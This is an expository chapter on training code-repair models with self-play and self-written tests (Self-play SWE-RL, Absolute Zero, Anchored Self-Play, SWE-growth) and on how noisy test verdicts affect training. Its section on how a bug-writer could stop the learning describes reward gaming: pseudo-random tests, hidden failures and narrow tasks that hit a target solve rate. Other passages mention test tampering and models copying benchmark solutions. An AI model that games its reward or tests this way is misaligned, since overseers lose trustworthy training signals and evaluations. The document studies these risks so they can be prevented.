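| GPT-5.6 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Benchmark's own tests | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Using tests from the untrained agent gave worse results than using no tests, just as poor tests had worsened Llama 3.1 8B's choice of programs. The trained pair scored 11.4 points higher than the original repair agent without tests, but 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent. The full system also uses more computation than a single attempt.

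In one successful case, a function in the web framework Django had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The repair agent's first fix skipped the check when the argument was empty. The test checked that an empty list raised an error. When it failed, the agent corrected the condition.

Test-writing skill carried over unevenly to other programming languages. ExecCritic's test agent, trained only on Python, succeeded on 66.7% of Rust tasks but 2.4% of Java tasks. Its training also relied on reference fixes, attempted fixes with known results, and examples from a stronger model, so ExecCritic needs more outside information than CURE. A model can create some of this information itself by planting bugs in working code, as in Self-play SWE-RL.

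## Self-play SWE-RL: a model that plants bugs and repairs them

ExecCritic's training needed bug reports with known fixes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), a method meant to work without them. SSR gives a model the code of a real software project, and the model creates its own repair tasks by breaking that code. The work comes mainly from Meta, and its first author, Yuxiang Wei, also led SelfCodeAlign.

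Self-play SWE-RL trains one model in two roles, set by its prompt. The bug-writer plants a bug in working code, and the solver tries to repair one. Both can run shell commands and edit files, and reinforcement learning in both roles updates the same parameters. Training a model on tasks it sets for itself is called self-play. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

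### From a repository to a repair task

The only input is a Docker image, a packaged environment that contains a project's source code and the other software it needs. The researchers don't tell the model which programming language the project uses, what tests it has or how to run them. The bug-writer has to find this out and then hand in five files:

- **Test list:** the names of the test files that will judge a repair.
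- **Test script:** the commands that run those tests.
- **Parser:** a short program that turns the printed test output into a pass or fail for each test.
- **Bug patch:** the change to the code that introduces the bug.
- **Test-weakening patch:** a change that deletes or loosens tests so that they no longer expose the bug.

Suppose a project contains the function from the running example, with tests for `[1, 2, 3]` and `[3, 3, 1]`. The bug patch removes the call to `set`, and the test-weakening patch deletes the test for `[3, 3, 1]`. All remaining tests pass, as they often do when a real bug goes unnoticed. Reversing the test-weakening patch then gives the solver its task:

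```diff
+def test_ignores_duplicates():
+    assert second_largest([3, 3, 1]) == 1
```

The prompt presents this as an improvement to the project's tests, and the solver has to make the code pass them. The prompt doesn't describe the bug in words. The researchers had tried letting the model write bug reports, but the reports copied the tests, made little sense or were all alike.

A program checks the five files before the solver sees a bug. The listed test files must exist in the original project and include every file that the test-weakening patch changes. The parser must give usable results, and enough tests must pass on the original code. The bug patch must change at least a set number of code files and make at least a set number of those tests fail. The test-weakening patch must then make some of the failing tests pass again.

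The last check tests whether every changed file contributes to the bug. Starting from the broken project each time, the computer restores one changed file to its correct version and runs the original tests. If restoring any one of the files doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the computer rejects the whole bug. This stops the bug-writer from using irrelevant edits to reach the minimum number of changed files. It also excludes some realistic bugs, because when faults in two files break the same test, repairing either file alone may not make any failing test pass.

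The solver receives the broken code with the weakened tests. The researchers first delete the project's version history, because it still contains the correct code. When the solver submits a repair, the computer restores the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by tampering with them. The solver's reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

These verdicts should be more reliable than verdicts from tests that a model writes from scratch, because the tests already belong to the project and the original code passes them. A misreading by the model therefore can't put a wrong expected value into them. The code writer and test writer also have less room for the collusion that Code-A1 was designed to prevent. However, unlike in RLEF, where some tests stay private, the solver sees the tests that define its task, so it could write code that satisfies them and little else. Wei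 and colleagues did not observe this but suggest hiding some of the tests in future.

### Second-order bugs

A failed repair is itself a bug, and one that the model made by accident. In the example, the solver might restore `set` but sort the numbers in the wrong direction:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs), reverse=True)[-2]
```

This returns 2 for `[1, 2, 3]`, as it should, but 3 for `[3, 3, 1]`. SSR can use this faulty code as a new task with the same tests. The researchers call such bugs higher-order bugs. They stop at the second order because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

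Second-order bugs add variety because a failed repair usually contains code that is complete but wrong, whereas many of the original bugs consist of missing code that the solver has to write again. PLUM's experiments also suggest that a model's own mistakes are more useful for training than artificial ones. But SSR doesn't report an experiment without second-order bugs, so their contribution is unknown.

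### The reward for a bug of the right difficulty

A bug that the solver always repairs teaches it little, and so does one that it never repairs. SSR therefore rewards the bug-writer according to the solve rate $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{bug}}(s) = \begin{cases} 1-(1+\alpha)s & \text{when some attempts succeed and some fail}\\ -\alpha & \text{when all succeed or all fail}\end{cases}$$

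The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.8, so a bug with a solve rate of 0.25 earns a reward of 1 − 1.8 × 0.25 = 0.55. A solve rate of 0.5 earns 0.1, and 0.75 earns −0.35. A valid bug that the solver always or never repairs earns −0.8, slightly more than the −1 for an invalid bug.

The formula seems to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but the solver typically makes only eight attempts per bug. If its true chance of success is $p$, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, and the bug-writer gets the penalty. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives an expected reward of

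$$R(p) = 1-(1+\alpha)\left[p+(1-p)^8\right]$$

With $p = 0.05$, there is a 66% chance that every attempt fails, and the expected reward is −0.28. The expected reward peaks at 0.37 when $p$ is about 0.26, close to the paper's optimum of around 0.2. Changing $\alpha$ changes the size of the reward but not the best value of $p$.

### Gains on real bug reports

Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. A standard training run used 512 H100 GPUs. SSR raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 points, or about 52 of the 500 tasks. It raised the score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder tasks, by 7.8 points, or about 57 tasks.

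The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, while SSR's tasks consist only of tests. The model's skill at repairing code therefore carried over to a kind of instruction that self-play didn't include. This is a larger change of format than in most of the experiments so far, although both kinds of task involve finding and fixing faults in a real project. The starting model had already been fine-tuned, so it could presumably already read bug reports.

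For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on human-written or human-curated issues with their tests, using the same projects and training settings. SSR scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Evaluation noise on SWE-bench Verified is typically about two points, so this consistent lead is better evidence than a small difference at a single checkpoint. The result doesn't show that a model writes better tasks than people do. SSR can keep producing new bugs from the same project, while the human data is a fixed collection, so the supply of fresh tasks may matter more than their quality.

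Both benchmarks have since lost much of their credibility. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. SSR's designers blocked this kind of copying in their training tasks.

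The gains are still good evidence that SSR works, because the same flaws affect the model's scores before and after training. The exact size of the gains is less certain.

### Which parts of self-play mattered

Several experiments changed one part of SSR at a time, with results averaged over all 1,231 benchmark tasks.

Training only the bug-writer made the model worse at repairing code. Training only the solver, on valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than full self-play. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from a supply of bugs that changes as it improves. Writing bugs may also teach the model directly, because it has to work out how a project's tests relate to its code, but the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

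The instructions for making bugs mattered too. The researchers compared three versions:

- **Direct injection:** the prompt simply asks for bugs. The model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and this version gave the worst results.
- **Removal:** the model deletes large pieces of code but keeps the project runnable. The solver has to work out what is missing from the rest of the project, and it learned more.
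- **Removal and history:** half of the approach is the same, but for some bugs the model searches the project's version history for past fixes and undoes them. This gave the best results, probably because it brings back mistakes that programmers really made.

The difficulty reward, by contrast, made almost no difference. The final model was nearly as good when the bug-writer simply got +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. The researchers suggest that a single noisy number gives the bug-writer too little information about what makes a bug hard. Bugs that are too easy or too hard also waste computation but do little harm.

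Training on more projects also seems to help. Training on 23 projects that appear in the benchmarks, using versions from before the benchmark tasks, did no better than training on a larger set of other projects. But the researchers could not keep scaling the method up, because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish.

### Absolute Zero and the case for outside material

SSR's difficulty reward is adapted from an earlier system that used no software projects at all. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a model to invent and solve small programming tasks with only a Python interpreter to check them. Each task is built from a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The model has to work out one part from the others, in one of three ways:

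- **Deduction:** predict the output. Given the correct program from the running example and the input `[3, 3, 1]`, the answer is 1.
- **Abduction:** find an input that produces a given output. For an output of 1, `[3, 3, 1]` and `[1, 2]` are both correct.
- **Induction:** write a program from a short description and half of the input-output examples. The other half stay hidden and test the result.

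The model started with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged, and then wrote new tasks after looking at some of its earlier ones. The interpreter supplied the outputs, so the model didn't have to predict them. A program was accepted if it ran without error, avoided certain risky packages and gave the same result twice. For a valid task with solve rate $s$, the task-writer's reward was $1-s$, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeded.

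| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Mathematics average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 → 71.3 | 65.3 → 69.1 | 17.5 → 25.3 | 27.5 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 80.5 → 83.5 | 69.3 → 69.6 | 19.9 → 31.7 | 23.9 → 39.1 |

The gains on contest problems and mathematics are large for a system trained without outside tasks. But both models started as base models, so part of the improvement may come from learning how to answer questions, as in SelfCodeAlign. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 37.0% in mathematics, almost as high as the version trained by self-play.

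Zhao and colleagues report that larger models gained more. This was true in mathematics, where the 3B, 7B and 14B coder models gained 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points, but not in programming, where they gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6. As in SSR, rewarding the task-writer was not essential. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model to write tasks, the overall average fell only from 46.8% to 45.4%.

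Wei and colleagues argue that this approach is limited because the model can only practise with what it already knows. A person with only a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not how a web framework handles user accounts, or the many other things programmers have put into real projects that don't follow from the rules of Python. SSR instead gives the model real projects to learn from.

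*SPICE* (2025) makes the same argument for reasoning in general. One role writes questions from a large collection of documents and the other answers them. This worked better than self-play without documents, which suffers from invented facts and from both roles knowing the same things.

The argument is convincing about knowledge but less so about skill. A model may know enough to solve a problem and still fail most of the time, as Codex did, and practice without new material can help it succeed more often. Absolute Zero's results are consistent with this. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same model and benchmarks, so it is hard to say how much of SSR's success comes from using real projects.

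### How a bug-writer could stop the learning

In SSR, the bug-writer is rewarded for a certain solve rate, which it could reach without teaching the solver anything. Wei and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. In chess, by contrast, a player improves by finding moves that the opponent can't answer, which forces the opponent to improve as well.

If the bug-writer could design the tests freely, it could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. Requiring the same result on every run wouldn't prevent this, because the test could compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. The same code would always get the same verdict, but different repairs would pass or fail by luck. Even with fixed tests, the bug-writer could hide random failures in the project and make the rest of the code too confusing for the solver to find them.

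A less extreme strategy is to keep to one narrow type of task and adjust its difficulty. For example, a task-writer could generate multiplication problems with longer and longer numbers. The solver would always fail some of the time, but it would learn nothing about other subjects. This could happen in Absolute Zero too.

These possibilities are theoretical, and the researchers did not observe any of them. They doubt a model would find the more elaborate strategies unless it understood its own training situation. Still, they recommend basing tasks on large amounts of varied real code and keeping the bug-writer close to its original instructions. Given these risks, it may be good that the difficulty reward had so little effect.

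### Anchored Self-Play: keeping the bugs realistic

A bug can pass every check and be suitably difficult without resembling the mistakes that occur in practice. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with single Python functions. Their bug-writer could edit a correct function in any way, and the solver saw the task, the broken function and the test output. Both roles used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct.

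To test the solver, the researchers built a benchmark with four broken versions of each of 127 functions. People made one version by putting bugs into correct code and another by editing incorrect code from GPT-5-mini. The other two contained natural mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B.

With plain self-play, the bug-writer's bugs became harder and the solver got better at fixing them. But the solver's benchmark performance rose early and then fell, most clearly on human-made bugs. Using separate models for the two roles didn't prevent this, which suggests that the reward is the cause. The tests can check whether a bug breaks the function, but not whether anyone would make that mistake.

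This study's reward was also based on difficulty but was simpler than SSR's. The table compares the three rewards for valid tasks.

| Solve rate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SSR | −0.8 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 |
| Plain self-play in Choi and colleagues | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |

Four repair attempts per bug allow only these five solve rates. The last reward therefore depends only on whether the attempts include both successes and failures. GRPO needs this mix to learn from the bug.

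Anchored Self-Play adds 900 reference bugs from the same four sources but different functions. The solver trains on a mix of these and new bugs. The bug-writer gets a bonus if its edit resembles the reference edits more than its recent edits did on average. An embedding model, which turns each edit into a list of numbers, measures the similarity to the five closest reference edits.

| Training | Human bugs | Human-edited model bugs | Qwen's mistakes | GPT-OSS's mistakes | Average |
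| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Solver only, with reference bugs | 58.3 | 30.7 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.9 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

Anchoring helped most with model-made bugs. With human bugs, the gain over plain self-play was only one or two functions. Mixing in reference bugs without the similarity bonus averaged 29.5%, and the bonus alone averaged 30.9%, so the method needs both. As few as 50 reference bugs helped.

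In this table, plain self-play does better on human bugs than the original model, which seems to contradict the decline Choi and colleagues describe. They chose checkpoints using separate validation tasks, so these scores may come from before the decline. In their comparison of shared and separate models, plain self-play solved only 31.7% of the human bugs, far fewer than the original model. The paper doesn't explain why the two plain self-play scores differ, but a later checkpoint could account for the lower one.

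Anchoring also has an advantage in the main results because its reference bugs come from the same sources as the test bugs. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 broken Python programs, the untrained model fixed 55.0%, plain self-play 58.7% and Anchored Self-Play 60.3%. Anchored Self-Play's lead over plain self-play was therefore 1.6 points, down from 7.0 in the main results.

Another experiment restricted the bug-writer to a fixed set of small code changes. The resulting solver averaged about 23%, worse than the untrained model. PLUM's artificial bugs had also made models worse. Limiting bugs to deletions and past versions, as SSR does, seems to be a better way to keep them realistic, although Choi and colleagues point out that such limits reduce variety.

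### SWE-growth: a teacher for bugs the solver can't fix

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to whole projects and found a different weakness. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct tried to repair each of 63 generated bugs four times. All four attempts failed on 47 bugs and all four succeeded on three. GRPO relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same bug, so these 50 bugs (79%) provided no training signal.

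A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts. SWE-growth uses such a model as a teacher, which stays unchanged while the other models train:

1. A bug-writer, trained separately from the solver, plants bugs. The tests check that each bug works as intended.
2. The solver tries to repair each bug four times. The teacher then tries the bugs that the solver didn't fix every time.
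3. If the solver never succeeded and the teacher succeeded at least twice, the solver learns from the teacher's repairs by supervised fine-tuning.
4. The updated solver tries again. GRPO then trains it on bugs that it repairs only some of the time and that the teacher repairs more often.

The bug-writer receives a reward of 1 if its bug is suitable for either kind of training. Unlike in SSR, it can receive this reward for a bug that the solver never repairs, as long as the teacher shows that the bug can be fixed.

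The next table shows results on SWE-Bench Pro and on TerminalBench 2.1, which measures how well a model works in a command-line environment. None of the models was trained on TerminalBench tasks.

| Training | SWE-Bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's repairs | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play SWE-RL with teacher | 29.9 | 14.7 |
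| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |

SWE-growth did best on both benchmarks, and the comparison with the fourth row suggests that choosing tasks carefully helps beyond the benefit of having a teacher. But the differences are small. Liang and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, which measures variation between tests of one trained model but not between training runs.

The low score for Self-play SWE-RL comes from a reimplementation with a different model and very little training, so it doesn't contradict Meta's results. The self-play tasks came from 101 resolved issues, and in one round GRPO trained on only nine bugs. SWE-growth also needs much more outside help than SSR, including known fixes for those issues, the teacher and some initial examples from another model, Kimi K3. A good part of its improvement therefore comes from distillation.

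The solver also improved with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, which solved slightly fewer benchmark tasks than the solver itself, so it did not simply copy a better model. It went from solving 195 to 208 of the 688 tasks that all the models completed, including 25 that neither it nor the teacher had solved before. Some of these may be luck, since a model that tries the same tasks again will solve a few new ones and fail a few old ones. In the experiment with the stronger teacher, the solver gained 65 tasks and lost 44.

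A stronger teacher wasn't always more useful either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 51.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 38.5% for the usual teacher, but the solver trained with it reached only 31.1%. Using 1,000 source issues instead of 101, along with more rounds of training, raised the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to the training tasks, from 32.0% to 33.3%. The TerminalBench score fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

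## What wrong test verdicts cost in training

Tests give some wrong verdicts in every system described so far, but few of the experiments measured how much those mistakes hurt training. A direct way to measure this is to add errors on purpose to a reliable check and train the same model on the results. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Chenyu Zhou and colleagues did this for rejection-sampling fine-tuning and, on a smaller scale, for GRPO. Other researchers have added errors to the rewards in reinforcement learning, and their results seem to conflict at first.

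### A strict and a lenient check for games

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues had Qwen3-14B write complete video games for Godot, an open-source game engine. The model received a one-paragraph brief and had to write the project's settings, scenes and scripts. They trained it on ten families of games, such as platformers, then tested it on 25 tasks from four other families: horror, rhythm, puzzle and shooter games.

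Two automatic checks were run on 888 game projects that the model wrote for the training briefs. The strict check starts the game without a display and accepts it only if the engine exits normally and reports no errors reading scripts or loading files. The lenient check opens and closes the project, ignoring script errors. The lenient check accepted 887 projects, and the strict check accepted 73.

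The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 111 reference projects. In each later round, the model wrote eight projects per training brief, and the researchers kept up to two that passed the strict check. They then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-14B again on the reference projects and the kept ones.

| Training | Projects that launch cleanly (%) | Tasks with a clean launch in 32 tries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
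| Reference projects only | 8.8 | 84 |
| One round, strict check | 13.6 | 88 |
| Two rounds, strict check | 30.9 | 100 |
| Three rounds, strict check | 42.2 | 100 |
| One round, lenient check | 8.6 | 84 |
| Extra copies of reference projects | 5.6 | 84 |

The first strict round, the lenient round and the copying experiment each added 67 projects, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences. In the lenient round, 54 of the 67 projects would have failed the strict check, and the model did not improve.

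Training mainly made rare successes more common. On four of the test tasks, the starting model never produced a clean launch in 32 tries, but it succeeded at least three times on each when given 512 more tries per task. The trained model succeeded 6 to 25 times in 32 tries.

A game that launches cleanly may still not fit its brief, though. To show this, the researchers wrote a generic project in which one object drifts and another follows the pointer. It launched without errors, but a judge that compared its scripts with the 25 briefs found that it fitted none of them. By the same judge's count, the share of the model's projects that both launched cleanly and fitted their brief rose from 5.0% to 14.4% over the three rounds, a much smaller rise than that in clean launches. The share of clean launches that fitted their brief fell from more than half to about a third.

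### The price of a false positive

The second set of experiments used APPS, a collection of programming problems with hidden tests. After brief training on 300 solutions, Qwen3-4B solved 20.4% of 470 test problems. It then wrote eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems. Zhou and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the hidden tests.

Each training set had 1,300 programs, and the sets differed only in how many were correct. In the sets with fewer correct programs, failing programs for the same problems replaced correct ones, so the problems and the amount of data stayed the same. The table shows the average gain over 23 training runs, next to the gain expected if it were exactly proportional to the share of correct programs.

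| Correct programs in the training set | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Proportional gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The match is very close. A check that accepts one wrong program for every correct one gives about half the benefit of a perfect check.

The rule has limits, however. In a related experiment, training only on programs that passed at least half of their tests, but not all, raised pass@1 by 2.11 points, so incorrect programs can still help. Training on programs that had valid syntax but failed at least one test lowered it by 0.10 points. A third set contained only correct programs, chosen differently from those in the table, and raised pass@1 by 5.15 points instead of 7.39, so the choice of correct programs evidently matters too.

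Wrong programs also seem to do harm beyond displacing correct ones. In another experiment, with 944 programs, replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered the score by 2.17 points. Deleting the same quarter lowered it by 0.91 points, and filling the gaps with copies of the remaining correct programs caused no measurable drop. The model probably imitates whatever mixture of programs it is trained on, including the mistakes.

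### Why lost correct programs cost so little

False negatives did much less harm. This time the model wrote 48 programs per problem. Zhou and colleagues simulated a check that rejected three quarters of each problem's correct programs, then filled the same 944 places from the rest. Pass@1 changed by −0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.74 to +0.63. Making a quarter of the training programs wrong instead changed it by −1.58 points, with an interval from −2.23 to −0.95.

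Rejecting correct programs wastes computation, but the lost programs don't matter if enough remain, because correct programs for the same problem are largely interchangeable. If a check rejects three quarters of the correct programs, the model has to generate about four times as many to fill the same training set.

Writing more programs didn't make up for a weak check, though. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points with the all-tests rule. With the near-miss rule, which accepts programs that pass at least half of their tests but not all, it added only 0.31 points, and the interval included zero. The all-tests rule with 8 samples beat the near-miss rule with 32.

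### When a perfect score is too much to ask

Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) found in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* that requiring programs to pass every test can discard useful data, even though the results above suggest making the check as strict as possible. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere on 70,000 synthetic programs, along with existing contest solutions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote most of the synthetic programs and their tests, so this was distillation, but the filter works as it would on self-generated data.

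In most programming languages, the model did best when programs had to pass only 60–80% of their tests, but the effect of a lower threshold depended on the prompt used to generate the tests. On one difficult benchmark, reducing the threshold from 100% to 70% lowered the score by half a point when the prompt was simple, but raised it by about a point when the prompt asked for edge cases that earlier tests missed.

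Requiring programs to pass more tests didn't always help. Going from one test to two raised average pass@1 by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The stricter filters removed a disproportionate share of the hard problems. That loss matters because, in another comparison, a training set with 40% hard problems beat one with 20% by 6 points.

Human experts then wrote tests for a sample of the programs. Of the programs that had failed the synthetic tests, 49% passed the tests written by junior experts. Those tests may have missed some errors, but the filter had probably thrown away many correct programs.

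The two studies' results are compatible because they involve different patterns of wrong rejections. Zhou and colleagues hid correct programs at random and kept every problem in the training set, whereas a faulty test rejects every correct program for its problem. In an invented example, a task has five tests, each with a 10% chance of expecting the wrong output. All five are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). For the other 41% of tasks, no correct program can pass every test, so the filter drops the task or keeps a wrong program that happens to agree with the tests. If programs have to pass only four of the five tests, correct ones pass on 92% of tasks. Model-written tests are probably wrong more often on hard tasks, which would explain why strict filters remove so many of them.

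So the best threshold depends on whether failed tests usually come from bad programs or bad tests. On APPS, which comes with its own tests, accepting only programs that passed every test gave a score 0.98 points higher than accepting any that passed at least half.

Correctness still mattered in the experiments with synthetic tests. Gureja and colleagues trained one model on programs that passed an average of 85% of their tests and another on programs that passed 5%, using the same problems for both. The first model scored 3 points higher.

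### Why untested answers helped in other experiments

The lenient training sets produced no improvement in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. This may seem odd, because SelfCodeAlign's base model improved a lot with randomly chosen answers, and simple self-distillation worked without any tests.

Part of the explanation is that they had removed every correct program from their lenient APPS set. An untested sample would contain some correct programs, perhaps one in five if the model did as well on the training problems as on the test problems. By the proportional rule, training on a sample with that share would add about 1.5 points.

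The lenient set in the game experiment included 13 projects that launched cleanly. By the same reasoning, the gain there should be about one point, which would be hard to detect with only 25 test tasks.

But removing correct answers can't be the whole explanation, because SelfCodeAlign's model improved even when all its training answers had failed their tests. That model probably still had to learn what a complete answer looks like. The models in the newer experiments had already learned this from the 300 solutions or 111 projects, so they had less to learn from wrong programs.

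The experiments also differed in their sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues at Apple chose settings that changed the model's probabilities in a useful way whether or not the programs were correct. The game experiment used an ordinary temperature of 0.7. Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered code sampled at a similar temperature, 0.8, made Qwen3-4B slightly worse.

Training on the lenient APPS set also lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight tries, from 41.5% to 38.3%. In the Apple study, by contrast, pass@5 on the newer contest problems rose for all six models. The drop on APPS might come from the sampling or from training only on failures.

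### False negatives in reinforcement learning

When tests wrongly fail a correct program, a filter only leaves it out, but reinforcement learning and preference learning can penalise it. Suppose a model writes four correct programs and the tests fail one. A filter keeps the other three and loses very little. GRPO gives those three an advantage of +0.58 each and the rejected one −1.73.

With correct verdicts, all four advantages would have been zero, so the training signal here comes entirely from the error. The largest part of that signal lowers the probability of a correct program. If such errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many groups, because every correct program is equally likely to be wrongly rejected. But a test that always rejects the same valid approach consistently trains the model to abandon it.

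Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of error in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B on 50 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with eight programs per group. In one version, a quarter of the wrong programs passed, and in another, a quarter of the correct programs failed. The table shows averages over eight training runs for each version.

| | Correct verdicts | False positives | False negatives |
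| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groups with no training signal | 48.8% | 36.7% | 14.1% |
| Size of the updates (gradient norm) | 0.293 | 0.318 | 0.405 |
| Reward by the correct verdicts | 0.696 | 0.629 | 0.608 |

A group of eight correct programs has a 10% chance (0.75⁸) of containing no false negative, which is why so few groups had no signal. The model trained with false negatives received the largest updates but wrote the fewest correct programs during training.

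On 150 separate test problems, the model trained with false negatives scored 1.90 points lower than the model trained with false positives. But the 95% interval runs from −5.08 to +0.96, so the experiment doesn't settle which error does more harm to performance on new problems. It does suggest that false negatives do some harm here, although they do almost none in filtering.

### Noise that slows learning

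Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, developed a theory of how random errors affect GRPO. It uses a single number, Youden's index:

$$J = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

FNR is the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and FPR the share of wrong programs that they accept. If $p$ is the model's chance of writing a wrong program for a task, the simplest version of the theory says that small updates change it at the rate

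$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. When $J$ is positive, the chance of a wrong program keeps falling, and errors only slow the fall. When $J = 0$, the verdicts contain no information, and when $J$ is negative, the model learns to write wrong programs.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with random errors in the rewards. Before training, the model scored about 12.8% on separate problems.

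| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2 |

The change around $J = 0$ is what the theory predicts. The claim that noisy training eventually catches up is less certain, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind.

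At the same index of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, while in the GRPO runs of Zhou and colleagues false negatives did more harm. Both differences are small and may be chance, but the formula may explain them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller deviation means larger updates. When a model solves only 13% of problems, rejecting 70% of its correct programs leaves very few passes and a standard deviation of 0.19, while accepting 70% of its wrong programs gives 0.44. The model should then learn about 2.3 times faster with the false negatives. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the model solved around 70% of its training problems, and at that level the formula predicts learning about 1.2 times faster with false positives. This calculation treats all problems as equally hard, which they are not, but it suggests that which kind of error does more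 harm may change as a model improves.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much random noise in test results training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result in some randomly chosen groups of programs. Without noise, the model's average score on separate problems was 89.0%. The score fell by less than a point when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and by about 2 points at 30%. Noise of 40% or more did serious damage. These estimates are rough, and the interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

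Reversing all the results in a group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$. With 20% noise, the average keeps its sign and 60% of its size. This formula leaves out a small penalty for answers without a code block. When the researchers instead reversed all the results of individual programs, 10% noise lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups. The 86.4% is based on only two runs, but a program that wrongly beats the others in its group plausibly does more harm than a group whose results are all reversed.

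The noise was also new each time the model saw a problem, so its effects could average out, whereas real mistakes tend to repeat. In a more realistic experiment, language models acted as judges, predicting the test results instead of executing the code. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run.

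### Mistakes that repeat

A gap in the tests, like the missing duplicates in the running example, lets the same mistake through every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such systematic errors using sums of decimal numbers, because a computer can always check the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a variant of GRPO. With correct verdicts, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

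Systematic false negatives only delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the check rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. A model can learn this way only if some correct answers still pass, so it can't learn a subject from a check that rejects every answer in that subject.

Systematic false positives were more dangerous. When the check accepted answers that were close to the right one, accuracy levelled off early. After about 50 updates, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The false-positive rate had risen towards 100%, which pushed Youden's index $J$ towards zero. The random-noise experiments couldn't show this, because they kept the error rates fixed.

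The researchers then made the check accept close but wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. A low error rate at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome.
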